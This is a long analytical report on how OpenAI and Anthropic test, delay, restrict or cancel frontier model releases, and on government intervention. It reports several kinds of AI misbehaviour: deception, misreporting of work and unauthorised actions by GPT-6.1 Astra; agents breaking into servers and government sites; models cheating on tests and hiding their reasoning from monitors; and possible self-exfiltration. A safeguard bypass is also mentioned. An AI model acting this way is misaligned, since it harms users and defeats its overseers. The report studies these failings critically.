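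Murati's motives are mixed. She now runs Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company that competes with OpenAI (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury*, 2026), and she testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and would tell one person the opposite of what he told another. But in 2023 she had wanted him to stay as chief executive and had pressed the directors to justify firing him, according to Khaleej Times. She described her criticism as "completely management related", saying that she had a very hard job and wanted Altman to lead clearly and stop undermining her. Her support for him in 2023 makes her more believable on this point than a witness who wanted him gone.

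In the cross-examination that KTVU recorded, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether he had misled people he did business with, and Altman said, "I do not think so." Molo then listed former colleagues who had accused him of dishonesty, including Murati, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever. Altman disagreed with how Molo described their testimony and asked to see it.

### What the court decided

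On May 18, 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed his claims, KTVU reported. Musk said he would appeal.

Musk had brought two claims against OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to the nonprofit, the for-profit company unwound, and Altman and Brockman removed from their posts, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Musk's lawyers used the safety reviews to argue that Altman couldn't be trusted and had neglected the nonprofit's mission. The jury did not have to decide whether any particular review had taken place.

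The claims failed on timing, so the court made no finding about the three episodes and didn't decide between Altman's account and those of Murati and Toner. The court also cleared Microsoft, which was accused of aiding OpenAI's alleged breach. But the judge had explained that clearing OpenAI would automatically clear Microsoft, so the result doesn't settle any question about the test in India.

Zico Kolter testified in OpenAI's defence that, in his experience, the company had not put profit ahead of safety. Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee, so he can describe how OpenAI treats its reviewers now. But he joined OpenAI's board in August 2024, after all three episodes, so he wasn't there when Altman and Murati disagreed about GPT-4 Turbo.

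After Altman returned in 2023, two new directors, Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers, oversaw an inquiry into his conduct that could have established the facts earlier. The New Yorker reported that the inquiry focused on whether he had committed a crime, and that many current and former employees were shocked that OpenAI never released a report. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had been briefed orally on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie".

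A few records could resolve most of the remaining disputes. The joint board's decisions on the three GPT-4 features would show what it had approved by the time Altman spoke to the directors. The date of the joint board's GPT-4 review would show how long Microsoft's test ran without approval. Any messages between Altman and Kwon about GPT-4 Turbo would show whether the lawyers had said what Altman told Murati they had.

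## Fixed launch dates and unfinished tests

Even if nobody tries to skip a review, a fixed launch date can leave reviewers too little time to finish it. Testers can't examine the final version of a model until researchers have finished training it, so if training runs late and the launch date doesn't change, the testers have less time.

### Where launch dates come from

Some launch dates come from a company's own events. OpenAI and Google hold annual conferences for software developers and announce the dates months ahead. Moving a conference is expensive, but the host can change what it launches there. OpenAI did this when it cancelled a release on the eve of its 2026 developer conference.

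A company may also pick a date because of a rival's announcement, but its chief executive can still postpone the launch. A date in a contract is harder to change because the partner has to agree. No public contract appears to commit a frontier lab to launching a model on a particular day. A partner with its own copy of a model can also set its own timetable, as Microsoft did when it tested GPT-4 in India.

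The best-documented funding deadline concerned OpenAI's legal structure, not a model release. Half of SoftBank's $40 billion investment in OpenAI depended on the company lifting its cap on investors' profits by early 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

Investors can still create pressure without naming a date. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 OpenAI was counting on raising another $100 billion and needed more subscription revenue to satisfy investors. Keegan's *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* reported that the company also had $1.4 trillion in deals to pay for. A late model could make it harder to raise the money and pay for the deals. That gives OpenAI a general reason to hurry, but it doesn't explain any particular launch date.

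OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock listing in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). A company about to sell shares has an obvious reason to want a successful launch first, but nothing public shows that the filing set the date of a model. OpenAI slowed its next major release, GPT-5.6, and planned to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, eyes 2027 IPO* (Riley, 2026). Governments can also move a launch date. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked for GPT-5.6 to go out in stages, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns.

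A lab's chief executive can usually change a launch date. The Florida Attorney General alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has personally chosen which ChatGPT features go into production. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can also delay a release, but the staff who run the tests can normally only ask for more time.

### A worked example

Suppose a lab plans to launch a model in 14 days, and testing takes 10 days. There is a 30% chance that the tests reveal a serious problem, which would take 8 days to fix and 4 more to retest. These numbers are invented for illustration.

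If the tests find nothing, the lab finishes on day 10, four days before the launch date. If they find a problem, it finishes on day 10 + 8 + 4 = 22, eight days late. The lab therefore has a 30% chance of missing the launch date.

The work takes either 10 days, with probability 0.7, or 22 days, with probability 0.3. The average is 13.6 days, which seems to fit within 14, so a manager who looks only at the average could easily miss the 30% chance that the work will run over.

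The table shows what happens if the model reaches the testers five days late.

| Testing starts | No problem (70%) | Problem (30%) | Chance of missing the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | Day 10, 4 days early | Day 22, 8 days late | 30% |
| 5 days late | Day 15, 1 day late | Day 27, 13 days late | 100% |

If testing starts on time and a problem turns up on day 10, the lab has these choices:

- postpone the launch by eight days;
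- launch on time without the affected feature, or only to a few trusted users;
- launch an older version that has already passed its tests;
- launch with the problem and fix it afterwards.

Even if the lab skipped the retest, it would miss the day 14 launch date, because the engineers would not finish the fix until day 18. To launch the full model on day 14, the lab would also need a quicker fix, such as a filter for the worst requests, and would have little time to check that it worked.

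If testing starts five days late, the ten days of tests will end a day after the launch, even if they find no problems. The lab will be tempted to cut testing to nine days, but the results would then arrive on launch day, when reviewers have no time to study them and any serious finding means cancelling at the last moment.

Real launches are often riskier than this, because a model has to pass several sets of tests. If two teams run independent tests side by side, each with a 30% chance of finding a problem, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7² = 51%. If the retest also has a 30% chance of failing, 9% of launches will need a second round of repairs. With the same 8 and 4 days, these would finish on day 34 at the earliest.

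The lab could protect the launch date by starting tests 22 days ahead, which leaves room for one round of repairs, but 70% of the time a finished model would sit unused for 12 days. The lab would waste less time by starting with the tests most likely to reveal a problem. If engineers can start a fix while the other tests continue, a problem found by day 2 can be resolved by day 14. Testing an earlier snapshot of the model can also save time, as long as later training doesn't change the result.

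### GPT-4o in May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, the day before Google's annual I/O conference. Palazzolo and Huang wrote in *OpenAI’s Impressive Engineering Feat with GPT-4o AKA ‘Her’* that the 26-minute demonstration may have stolen "some thunder" from Google.

In July The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the model's May launch date, and that some of the safety team felt pressured to speed through the tests for catastrophic risks to meet it. The Post cited three people familiar with the matter, one of whom said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began, and the testers fitted the tests into a single week despite complaints from employees.

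The most detailed account came from a member of OpenAI's preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously but largely defended the tests. He realised in April that time would be short, and agreed with Mira Murati and other leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start testing as soon as the final model arrived. It had human evaluators ready in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

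The fallback plan was a good idea because it meant a bad result wouldn't force executives to choose between an embarrassing cancellation and a dangerous release. It also makes the party invitations weaker evidence of recklessness, since OpenAI could have held the party for the older version. But the plan depended on someone recognising an alarming result in time, and OpenAI had left the Safety Advisory Group little time to do so. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, but they objected that the company was treating its new safety process as an afterthought.

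OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though it recognised that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said it had run extensive internal and external tests to meet its voluntary commitments to the White House, and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. These included the voice function, which OpenAI delayed until the autumn, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. The preparedness team's representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests, but admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

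Other evidence supports part of OpenAI's reply. The week covered only the tests for catastrophic risks. Outside testers had started on earlier versions in March, and OpenAI says more than 70 external experts helped assess the model's risks. In August, OpenAI published the results in its *GPT-4o System Card*. The model scored "borderline medium" for persuasion and low in the other three risk categories. OpenAI's limit was medium, so GPT-4o passed. If the earlier version had also been well below the limit, a short check of the final one may have been enough. But outsiders couldn't see these scores until about three months after the launch.

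### What later lawsuits add

The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, has sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning the date of Google's event. It also alleges that he personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for ways the model could cause harm. The family's lawyer told Time that OpenAI did a week of testing instead of months because "they wanted to beat Google Gemini".

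OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company has also argued that GPT-4o went through extensive mental-health evaluations before launch, Times of AI reported.

The Post's article supports the claim of a rushed week, but it doesn't report that Altman overruled anyone or that OpenAI chose the date because of Google's conference. The timing, one day before the conference, is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the motive is an inference. Another lawsuit, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), repeats the allegation about Altman, but it quotes the same anonymous remark about the launch party, so it isn't independent confirmation on that point.

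The Raine family also argues that the GPT-4o launch drove out senior safety researchers. OpenAI announced Ilya Sutskever's resignation the next day, but he had been absent from the company since Altman's return in November 2023. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, described safety work as "rushed and not very solid" because of shipping dates. He resigned in February 2024, so his remark suggests the problem existed before GPT-4o but is not first-hand evidence about that model's tests.

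The link between the short week of testing and Raine's death is weaker still. That week's tests were for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. No public evidence shows that another week or two of those tests would have revealed how the model behaved in long conversations with a suicidal teenager.

### The tests of o3

Held had said that OpenAI would allow more time for the process in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that testers had recently been getting just days to evaluate new models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who said the tests had become less thorough. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, said that GPT-4 had six months of testing, whereas the testers of o3 had days. One current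 tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless" and said that this was the time for more caution.

The comparison probably exaggerates the change. OpenAI said outside testers of o3 also had early checkpoints, so for some of them the few days may have been only the last stage of testing. A company can also reuse tests it built for earlier models. But the Financial Times' sources blamed the shorter tests on competition with Meta, Google and xAI. That is better evidence of a link than the timing of a launch alone, though the sources may have been guessing at what their leaders were thinking.

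### The "code red" and GPT-5.2

On December 1, 2025, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. His memo called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and told staff to delay other projects, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Fortune reported that he also promised that the following week would bring a new reasoning model that beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's own tests.

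That Friday, The Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had moved the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to December 9. TMTPost relayed the report in *OpenAI Reportedly Accelerates GPT-5.2 Release Following CEO's 'Code Red' Alert*. OpenAI launched the model on December 11, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI's executives denied that they were reacting to Google and said they had been working on the model for "many months", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but wasn't the reason for launching that week. Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that business customers such as Harvey and Notion had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean OpenAI had finished it before Altman's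 memo.

Both accounts could be true. OpenAI could have finished the model in November, planned to launch it in late December and then decided to launch a week or two earlier. The customers' trials don't show whether OpenAI had enough time for safety tests, because the customers were mainly testing how well the model did their work.

None of these reports says that OpenAI shortened a safety test. The TechCrunch article *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* mentions that some employees reportedly asked for a later launch, but they wanted more time to improve the model. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed the safety protocols. That the code red weakened safety testing is therefore only inferred from the short timetable. The evidence about GPT-4o is much stronger, because a member of the team responsible for the tests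 said testing had been squeezed.

The urgency also faded quickly. Altman later indicated that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, and OpenAI expected to end the code red in January, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. In hindsight, OpenAI could probably have waited another week or two to launch GPT-5.2, though Altman couldn't have known that on December 1.

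### The case for deadlines

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company had declared several code reds to get staff to drop less important work and concentrate on one goal. He called this a "focusing effort" in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Deadlines can also focus testers. OpenAI's preparedness team knew when GPT-4o would launch, so it held dry runs and booked evaluators for the model.

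Testing also has no natural end. Each additional test without a failure lowers the plausible failure rate a little further, so somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough.

Delaying a launch can make users less safe. OpenAI said GPT-5.2 was better than its earlier models at answering people in mental distress. If so, delaying it for more testing would have left those people with a worse model for longer. This argument is strongest for a modest update to a product people already use, and much weaker for a model with new and dangerous abilities, because the older model lacks them.

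In a 2025 TED conversation that the Raine family quotes in its complaint, Altman argued that companies learn to make AI safe by releasing it and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Users do find problems that testers miss, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But by Altman's reasoning, the case for learning this way gets weaker as the stakes rise.

Customers may also object to waiting. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The suit concerns an alleged agreement among competitors, so it doesn't suggest that a lab would break the law by deciding on its own to test for longer. The generative AI boom might not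 have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). People who like the products have benefited from that speed.

These are good arguments for having deadlines, but not for cutting testing time whenever other work runs late. If testers run out of time and skip a test, outsiders may never know, whereas customers can see when engineers have left out a feature. Managers can come to treat the date as fixed and the checks as flexible, a danger that NASA's history also illustrates.

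A lab can keep most of the benefit of a deadline by setting one for the people who build the model. They would have to hand the final version to the testers by a set date, and the lab would postpone the launch by a day for every day they were late. In the example above, a handover five days late would move the launch from day 14 to day 19, and the chance of missing the date would stay at 30% instead of rising to 100%. Postponing is easier if the lab hasn't announced the launch date. Altman didn't publicly hint at GPT-5.2's launch until the day before, when he posted a video of himself cooking with garlic, a reference to the model's code name.

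## Releases that were delayed, restricted or cancelled

Between April and September 2026, frontier labs publicly held back three new models because of test results. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and then cancelled its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, Anthropic announced that it would not make Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available. Over the previous few weeks, its staff had used the model to find thousands of security flaws unknown to the software's developers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

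If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone, attackers could have searched for such flaws as easily as the people trying to fix them. A head start helps maintainers a lot because they have to write a patch and get users to install it. Anthropic also wrote that before a wider release it needed ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test these safeguards on a less dangerous Claude Opus model.

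According to thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, was the only earlier model that a lab had at first kept entirely from the public. OpenAI held it back as a general precaution because it didn't know what effect the model would have, and the model turned out to be harmless. Anthropic had much better evidence of danger, since the maintainers could check the flaws it reported to them.

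Anthropic named eleven launch partners: the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chip and network-equipment makers NVIDIA, Cisco and Broadcom; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The terms limited use to cybersecurity work. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay. Google and Microsoft build competing models, which suggests that Anthropic chose them for the software they maintain. Organisations outside the group had to wait for their suppliers to fix the flaws.

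By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was extending access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 had safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Those who already had Mythos Preview got a less restricted version, Mythos 5. The public waited about nine weeks for a model of this class and never got Mythos Preview.

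Outsiders can't tell whether Dario Amodei, a larger group or the Responsible Scaling Officer decided to restrict the model. In the system card, Anthropic wrote "we decided" and named nobody. The Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement on how the model changed the company's risk assessment, but that assessment did not require a restriction, so the decision went beyond what the safety framework required.

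*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* accuses the company of missing its own policy's deadline for publishing a risk analysis of Mythos. Anthropic published the analysis when it announced the model on April 7, but many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Whether the analysis was late depends on whether the partners' early access counted as a public deployment.

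### The GPT-6 Astra delay

On August 7, OpenAI announced it could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability, the level at which its rules require safeguards even during development. It expanded its safety tests and paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI also said it would eventually release the model. Axios called the delay perhaps the first public case of a frontier lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

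OpenAI also paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July. It then continued with smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but held back some larger training runs, meant for future versions of Astra, until it had set higher safety and security standards for them. The main run restarted on August 28, though OpenAI was still holding back some small experimental runs on September 1.

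Anthropic did not slow down when OpenAI did. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that, days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a late model could have been expensive. In February, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it argued that a company that stops alone lets less careful rivals set the pace of development. OpenAI's delay is some evidence that a lab can stop alone for a few weeks, but it was too short to show what a lab would lose in a long pause.

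OpenAI used the time partly to find out how dangerous the model was. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by experts, it built an attack that could run commands on a person's computer, and opening a malicious page in the browser was enough to trigger it. By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

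Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had to reduce the risk that people would use it for attacks and the risk that it would take harmful actions nobody had asked for. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. In a set of tests designed to trick models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI relied on other safeguards to catch some of the requests Astra didn't refuse. To limit harmful actions by the model itself, OpenAI relied on its new alignment tests and extended its internal monitoring to customers' use of the model, so that it could stop suspicious tasks.

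These conditions were demanding, but OpenAI set them and judged whether it had met them. It warned customers that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after its first warning. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* describes a staged release. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak access programme got the model first, and OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers "in the coming days". Only a small group of trusted testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities.

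### The GPT-6.1 Astra cancellation

OpenAI planned to launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October. On September 28, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the launch after its researchers raised concerns during testing (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed the report that day, one day before its annual developer conference.

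Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It would push ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Each failing makes the other more dangerous. If a model deletes the wrong files and reports the mistake, the user may be able to restore them, but if it reports that everything went as planned, the user may not find out until much later.

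Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, the model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The persistence and the unauthorised behaviour may have had the same cause. A model that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle will finish more tasks, but some obstacles are there because the user or the company wants the model to stop.

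OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Beaumont, reporting for the Associated Press, called the decision a delay. Zeff reported that the company would instead work on the safety of future, more capable models. OpenAI therefore abandoned this version but not the Astra line.

Outside experts mostly approved of the decision but disliked how OpenAI had reached it. The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* quotes Fazl Barez, of the University of Oxford, who called it "great news" that companies will stop a release when safety tests fall short. He wanted independent oversight of such decisions and a way for outsiders to learn how companies make them. Denis Newman-Griffis, of the University of Sheffield, called the decision a small step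 and wanted governments to set enforceable limits. Andrea Baronchelli, of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but noted that the published information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. A lab that can cancel a release at its own discretion can also approve a similar model next time, and the public would have little basis for objecting to either choice.

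Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral", and nothing public suggests that a government or outside evaluator required it. Less is known about who at OpenAI made it. Researchers raised the concerns and Jain explained the decision, so the safety staff's view evidently prevailed, but that doesn't show they could have stopped the launch if Sam Altman had disagreed. Under OpenAI's rules, Altman or his deputy makes the final decision and the board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, so the order could have come from one of the two executives or from the committee.

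### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. The company seems to have made more progress on preventing unauthorised actions than on honest reporting. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated office work and did about as well on most other alignment tests. But in two tests they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

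OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions, but developers who connect the model to their own software may not get the same protection. This fix also fits a worry Barez had expressed in September, that a company can improve a model's results on the tests that revealed a problem without fixing its cause. He wanted evidence that any improvement holds beyond those tests.

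The comparison with GPT-6 Astra doesn't show how much more honest GPT-6.2 Astra was than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The improvement may have been large even though GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on these two tests. Failing to mention a missing file is also less serious than claiming to have done work that was never done. OpenAI could reasonably have cancelled one model and released the other, but it has published no limit on dishonest reporting, so outsiders can't check that it applied the same standard to both.

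### Models that staff think are unsafe to release

Some employees doubt that another round of training will fix such problems. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on November 24 that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believed these models could be safely released.

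The sources gave two main reasons. Companies train models by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models are better at cheating, sometimes by getting around safety restrictions. The most advanced models also show less of their reasoning, or write a misleading version of it for the people and programs that monitor them. One researcher said that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

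Some of the employees think the problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. The number of sources makes it unlikely that Mills was relaying one person's grievance, but it doesn't show what share of the staff agree. The sources are anonymous, so readers can't tell how many of them had worked with the models.

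OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of its models, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt its own interests. As an example, it said it had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

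Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company's staff used Mythos Preview for coding, generating data, training other models and security work, often with little human involvement. Because the model was not on general sale, Anthropic left risks from outside use out of the analysis. It still had to consider whether the model might hide a weakness in the company's code, undermine safety research, corrupt the training data of later models, or copy itself out of the company's control. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to do most of these things. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

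Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face break-in. Cancelling a launch after a dangerous test result addresses only part of the danger if the company's staff keep using the model in their daily work.

Keeping a model inside the company reduces some risks. Criminals can't buy access to it, and staff can watch a few thousand users much more closely than many millions. But it can also weaken oversight, because reviews tied to a launch may never take place and outsiders may not know the model exists. The company also keeps the benefits for itself. Mills reports that some people favour a compromise in which the labs keep their best models and use them to provide particular services to businesses and scientists. That would spread some of the benefits, but the labs would still have to control the models.

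### What made stopping possible

Clear test results made it easier for both companies to stop. At Anthropic, anyone who doubted that Mythos Preview was dangerous could look at the attacks it had written. OpenAI's reviewers didn't have to agree on how much deception was acceptable in general, because GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than a model the company already sold. But OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra even though it didn't yet know whether the model had reached the threshold. A worse score also doesn't always stop a launch, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra despite its results on the two reporting tests.

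It also helped that each company already had a good model on sale. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra 25 days before it cancelled the successor, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the cancellation, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. Cancelling was easier because customers lost only an upgrade they had never used. But this can't be the whole explanation, because an established lab nearly always has an earlier model to sell. OpenAI had one in May 2024, yet it still squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week.

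Public incidents probably influenced OpenAI's decision more than Anthropic's. In the week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It promised to resume only with additional safeguards. It would have struggled to justify launching a model that was worse at staying within its instructions, especially with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day. This is an inference from the timing, and the test results alone might have led OpenAI to cancel. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview three months before the Hugging Face break-in, so a lab can act without a scandal of that size.

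Formal rules clearly explain only one of the three decisions, the delay of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's framework defined the Critical level in advance and required safeguards for it, so the people who wanted to slow down could cite a rule. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its framework didn't require it to. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra fits OpenAI's 2025 promise to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, but OpenAI hadn't specified how much deception was too much.

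None of these decisions kept the company out of the market for long. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks after its first warning and replaced the cancelled model in seven weeks. Anthropic was selling a model of Mythos Preview's class within about nine weeks. It would be much harder for a lab to hold back its best model for a year while a rival sold an equivalent one. Anthropic's pause on general releases at the end of November could test whether a lab would do that, if the pause lasts and other companies keep launching.

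## Government power over release

Most laws on frontier AI make companies publish or report something around the time of a release, but leave the release decision to the company. In June 2026 the US government went further, forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models already on sale and persuading OpenAI to delay the general release of one of its models. Both happened within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing of AI models.

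### The June 2026 executive order

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), whose rules on models concern only advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can choose to ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" who get it early.

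The 30 days end when those partners get the model, so if they use it for two weeks before a general launch, the public waits about six weeks from the day the government got access. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, Hayes, Jolson and colleagues describe the 30 days as a review before public release, which makes the possible wait look shorter than it is.

Trump's order doesn't authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that he could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority, and that the order cited none.

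Officials finished the voluntary framework around August 1 but didn't publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the text on September 1, according to its page *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the government declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

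Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's list of the records it withheld. The list includes the seven-page framework and 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, in which the government told AI labs which partners it had cleared for early access. When asked for the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to a draft of the executive order, which it also withheld. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials apply the same rules to every company.

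### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

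Anthropic disputed the danger. Amazon's technique had led Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran this comparison itself while trying to get its products back on sale.

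Commerce has published less of its side. Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global reported. He said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Only Anthropic has reported that view, which would be odd for the center to hold about the old safeguards if its own evaluation had justified the withdrawal.

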